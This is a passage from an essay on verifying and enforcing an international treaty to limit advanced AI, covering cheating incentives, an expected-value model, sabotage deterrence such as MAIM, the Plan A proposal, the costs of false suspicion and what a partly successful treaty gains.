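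Military research could also change the military balance with little construction. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all. If AI made research on detecting them ten times as fast, a decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the resulting sensors might undermine that deterrent. The AI's owner would still have to build and place the sensors, but that would be much easier to disguise than building an army of drones.

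The protection that visibility offers therefore depends on how far the covert system surpasses human ability. A system that does the work of good engineers would need a great deal of machinery before it threatened another major power, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need.

### Why a frightened government might still cheat

In the AI Futures Project discussion, the critic expects that neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project if both feared AI enough to sign such a treaty. Another participant replied that each country would still gain from having slightly stronger AI than was best for both together. If they feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The critic answered that countries sometimes honour commitments even when cheating would benefit them. The participant pointed out that this was a different reason from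 fear, which would determine where the countries set the limit, while keeping to it would depend on honour or transparency.

A rough calculation shows when fear is enough. Let p be the chance that cheating brings an advantage worth V, q the chance of losing control and suffering a loss L, and d the chance of discovery, which brings a penalty S. Cheating pays when

p × V > q × L + d × S.

The table uses arbitrary units in which both a decisive advantage and a loss of control are worth 100.

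| Case | Expected gain | Expected loss from losing control | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a decisive advantage, 10% chance of losing control, no penalty | 20 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| The same, but a 30% chance of losing control | 20 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Small breach just above the limit, no penalty | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| First case, with a penalty of 20 and a 70% chance of discovery | 20 | 10 | 14 | No |
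| The same, with a 35% chance of discovery | 20 | 10 | 7 | Yes |

Fear of losing control would deter a government from attempting superintelligence if it thought the risk was high enough. That fear would do much less to deter a small breach of the treaty, which adds only slight danger. But small breaches can accumulate, and the government's own scientists would have a professional interest in reporting that the next step was safe.

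The inequality leaves out the fear that the other side is already cheating. A government with this fear might start its own project for protection, even if it would have preferred that nobody had one. Its rival could then discover the project and conclude that its own earlier suspicions had been correct.

It also treats a government as a single person. Kokotajlo points out that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence could help in domestic political struggles. A leader might therefore value a secret project for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. For the same reason, legislators and opposition parties should want inspections even if they trust the other signatory.

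Restraint would be hardest if a method were so efficient that each government could run superintelligence without the other knowing. One participant in the discussion noted that the deal would then survive only if each government was convinced enough of the danger to refuse to use the method, even though its rival could secretly use it. That is possible, but it requires much more conviction than signing a treaty whose violations inspectors can find.

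### Threats of sanctions and sabotage

Threatened penalties can make up for too little fear only if someone carries them out. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that most international institutions lack the means to enforce limits on AI. The United Nations generally cannot override states on technology, and its need for consensus tends to weaken agreements. Enforcement would therefore fall mainly to the United States and China, each judging its greatest rival.

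In the table's first case, cheating has an expected net gain of 10 before any penalty. A 70% chance of discovery would deter it if the penalty exceeded about 14; at 35%, the penalty would have to exceed about 29. The critic thinks that once the world had dismantled its chip industry, espionage would have more than a 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and that bombing would very likely follow. A government that believed both would expect a far larger penalty for cheating than ordinary sanctions.

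Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, relies on a similar threat. Any state that tried aggressively to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs and, at the extreme, attack its data centres. The people who proposed MAIM believe it already describes the strategic situation, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

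But a saboteur has to find the project first, so MAIM should work much better against an open breakout in a giant data centre than against chips on several military bases. Even a successful attack might only delay the project. In the catch-up model, destroying 400,000 of a project's 500,000 chips would set it back one and a half to four years. Copies of its weights and methods could survive elsewhere, and the attack would probably end the treaty.

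Under Plan A, the two countries would make their data centres vulnerable. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Each country would find its chips there hard to defend, but could destroy them before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on a smaller reserve of chips agreed in advance. The planners hope this would return the two sides to something like their earlier balance without a war over the data centres.

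Friedman doubts that vulnerability would bring stability. Countries can hide or protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, but these data centres would be valuable and exposed, and their owners might have to use them before losing them. During a false alarm, either government could be tempted to seize or destroy them before the other acted.

Destroying the legal chips would also make a hidden cache more important. If the two sides cut 2 billion legal chips to a combined reserve of 20 million, a cache of 500,000 would rise from 0.025% of the legal stock to 2.5%. A side that cheated might therefore benefit from provoking the destruction meant to deter cheating.

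### The harm done by false suspicion

Nuclear deterrence benefits from fairly clear warning. In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A points out that radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers, and that each side knows the other can detect them. For AI, governments would have to rely on experts who notoriously disagree. A president might order the destruction of hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips because most of a committee thought a rival's model had become too capable.

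A government might also use the power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic imagines China deciding that it would gain from destroying everyone's GPUs because its economy depends on them less than America's does. An unstable American president might trigger the destruction on impulse. Each government would consider these possibilities before signing, so they are also obstacles to reaching a treaty.

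Plan A has no detailed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic asked whether the plan was a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. A planner replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on no deal, and invited better proposals.

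The earlier example of an alarm shows how costly quick punishment could be. After one alarm, the chance of a real covert project was 64%, so a policy of attacking after every such alarm would hit an honest country more than a third of the time. If P is the probability that the project is real, attacking makes sense only when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm of attacking an honest country by a factor of at least

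(1 − P) / P.

At 64% this ratio is about 0.6. At 14%, the result when analysts began with only a 1% suspicion, it is about 6. Requesting a visit would be reasonable in either case, but only very strong evidence would justify an air strike.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects to be punished anyway loses less by cheating. If f is the chance that an honest country is punished, cheating adds only (d − f) × S to its expected penalty. Suppose a country that cheats has a 70% chance of being discovered over ten years, and an honest country has a 40% chance of a false alarm. If governments punished every alarm with a penalty of 20, cheating would add 6 to the expected penalty instead of 14. In the table's first case, the total added loss would then be 16, less than the expected gain of 20, so the country would again benefit from cheating.

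Friedman recommends that a treaty start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and include outside arbitration, reversible concessions and notice periods before withdrawal. Reversibility matters most when evidence is weak. A government that turns out to be wrong can lift sanctions and apologise, but it cannot restore a destroyed data centre or easily persuade the victim to accept inspectors again.

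### What a partly successful treaty gains

A treaty may be worth signing even if cheats eventually defeat it. If a treaty held China to 0.5% of the world's AI compute instead of 15%, China would have a thirtieth as many chips. In the catch-up model, that would delay it by about three years if methods improve threefold a year, or about nine at the slower rate, even if every new method leaks. An American covert project held to the same 0.5% would be delayed even longer, because the United States would otherwise have far more chips.

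The planners' estimate of the risk of breakdown also looks less discouraging when measured in years. If the yearly risk is constant and the chance of breakdown over a decade is 50%, a treaty would be in force for an average of 7.2 of its first ten years. Some of those years might be less useful, since the treaty could weaken slowly before it collapsed.

The benefit of a slowdown depends on what people do with the time. The Plan A author who made the 20% estimate gives the world a 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well. These are again one person's judgements, and the last assumes that the plan works. By these estimates, crude limits add 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and carrying out Plan A well adds another 45. The author also thinks a badly managed slowdown could do harm by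 using up political support and leaving the world with more chips when the race resumed.

Much of the disagreement about a halt comes from this difference. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) in ten years. He thinks a billion fast AI researchers might do it in a few years if they were honest and as capable as human researchers. If a project broke a halt in its tenth year, the world might therefore be little better prepared than when the halt began, whereas under Plan A researchers would have had much more help. But that help would come from the same highly capable systems that Scher and colleagues want to forbid until somebody knows how to make them safe.

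Safety research would spread along with other research, so after ten years of open publication a covert project could use it to make its own system easier to control, which would reduce the danger to everyone. The project might not use safety methods that required much more computing, because a project with 100 or 1,000 times fewer chips than its rivals has the least computing to spare.

Cooperation can also survive known cheating. Kokotajlo compares his preferred arrangement to the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments did not trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but American and Soviet staffs kept coordinating supplies and military plans until they won the war.
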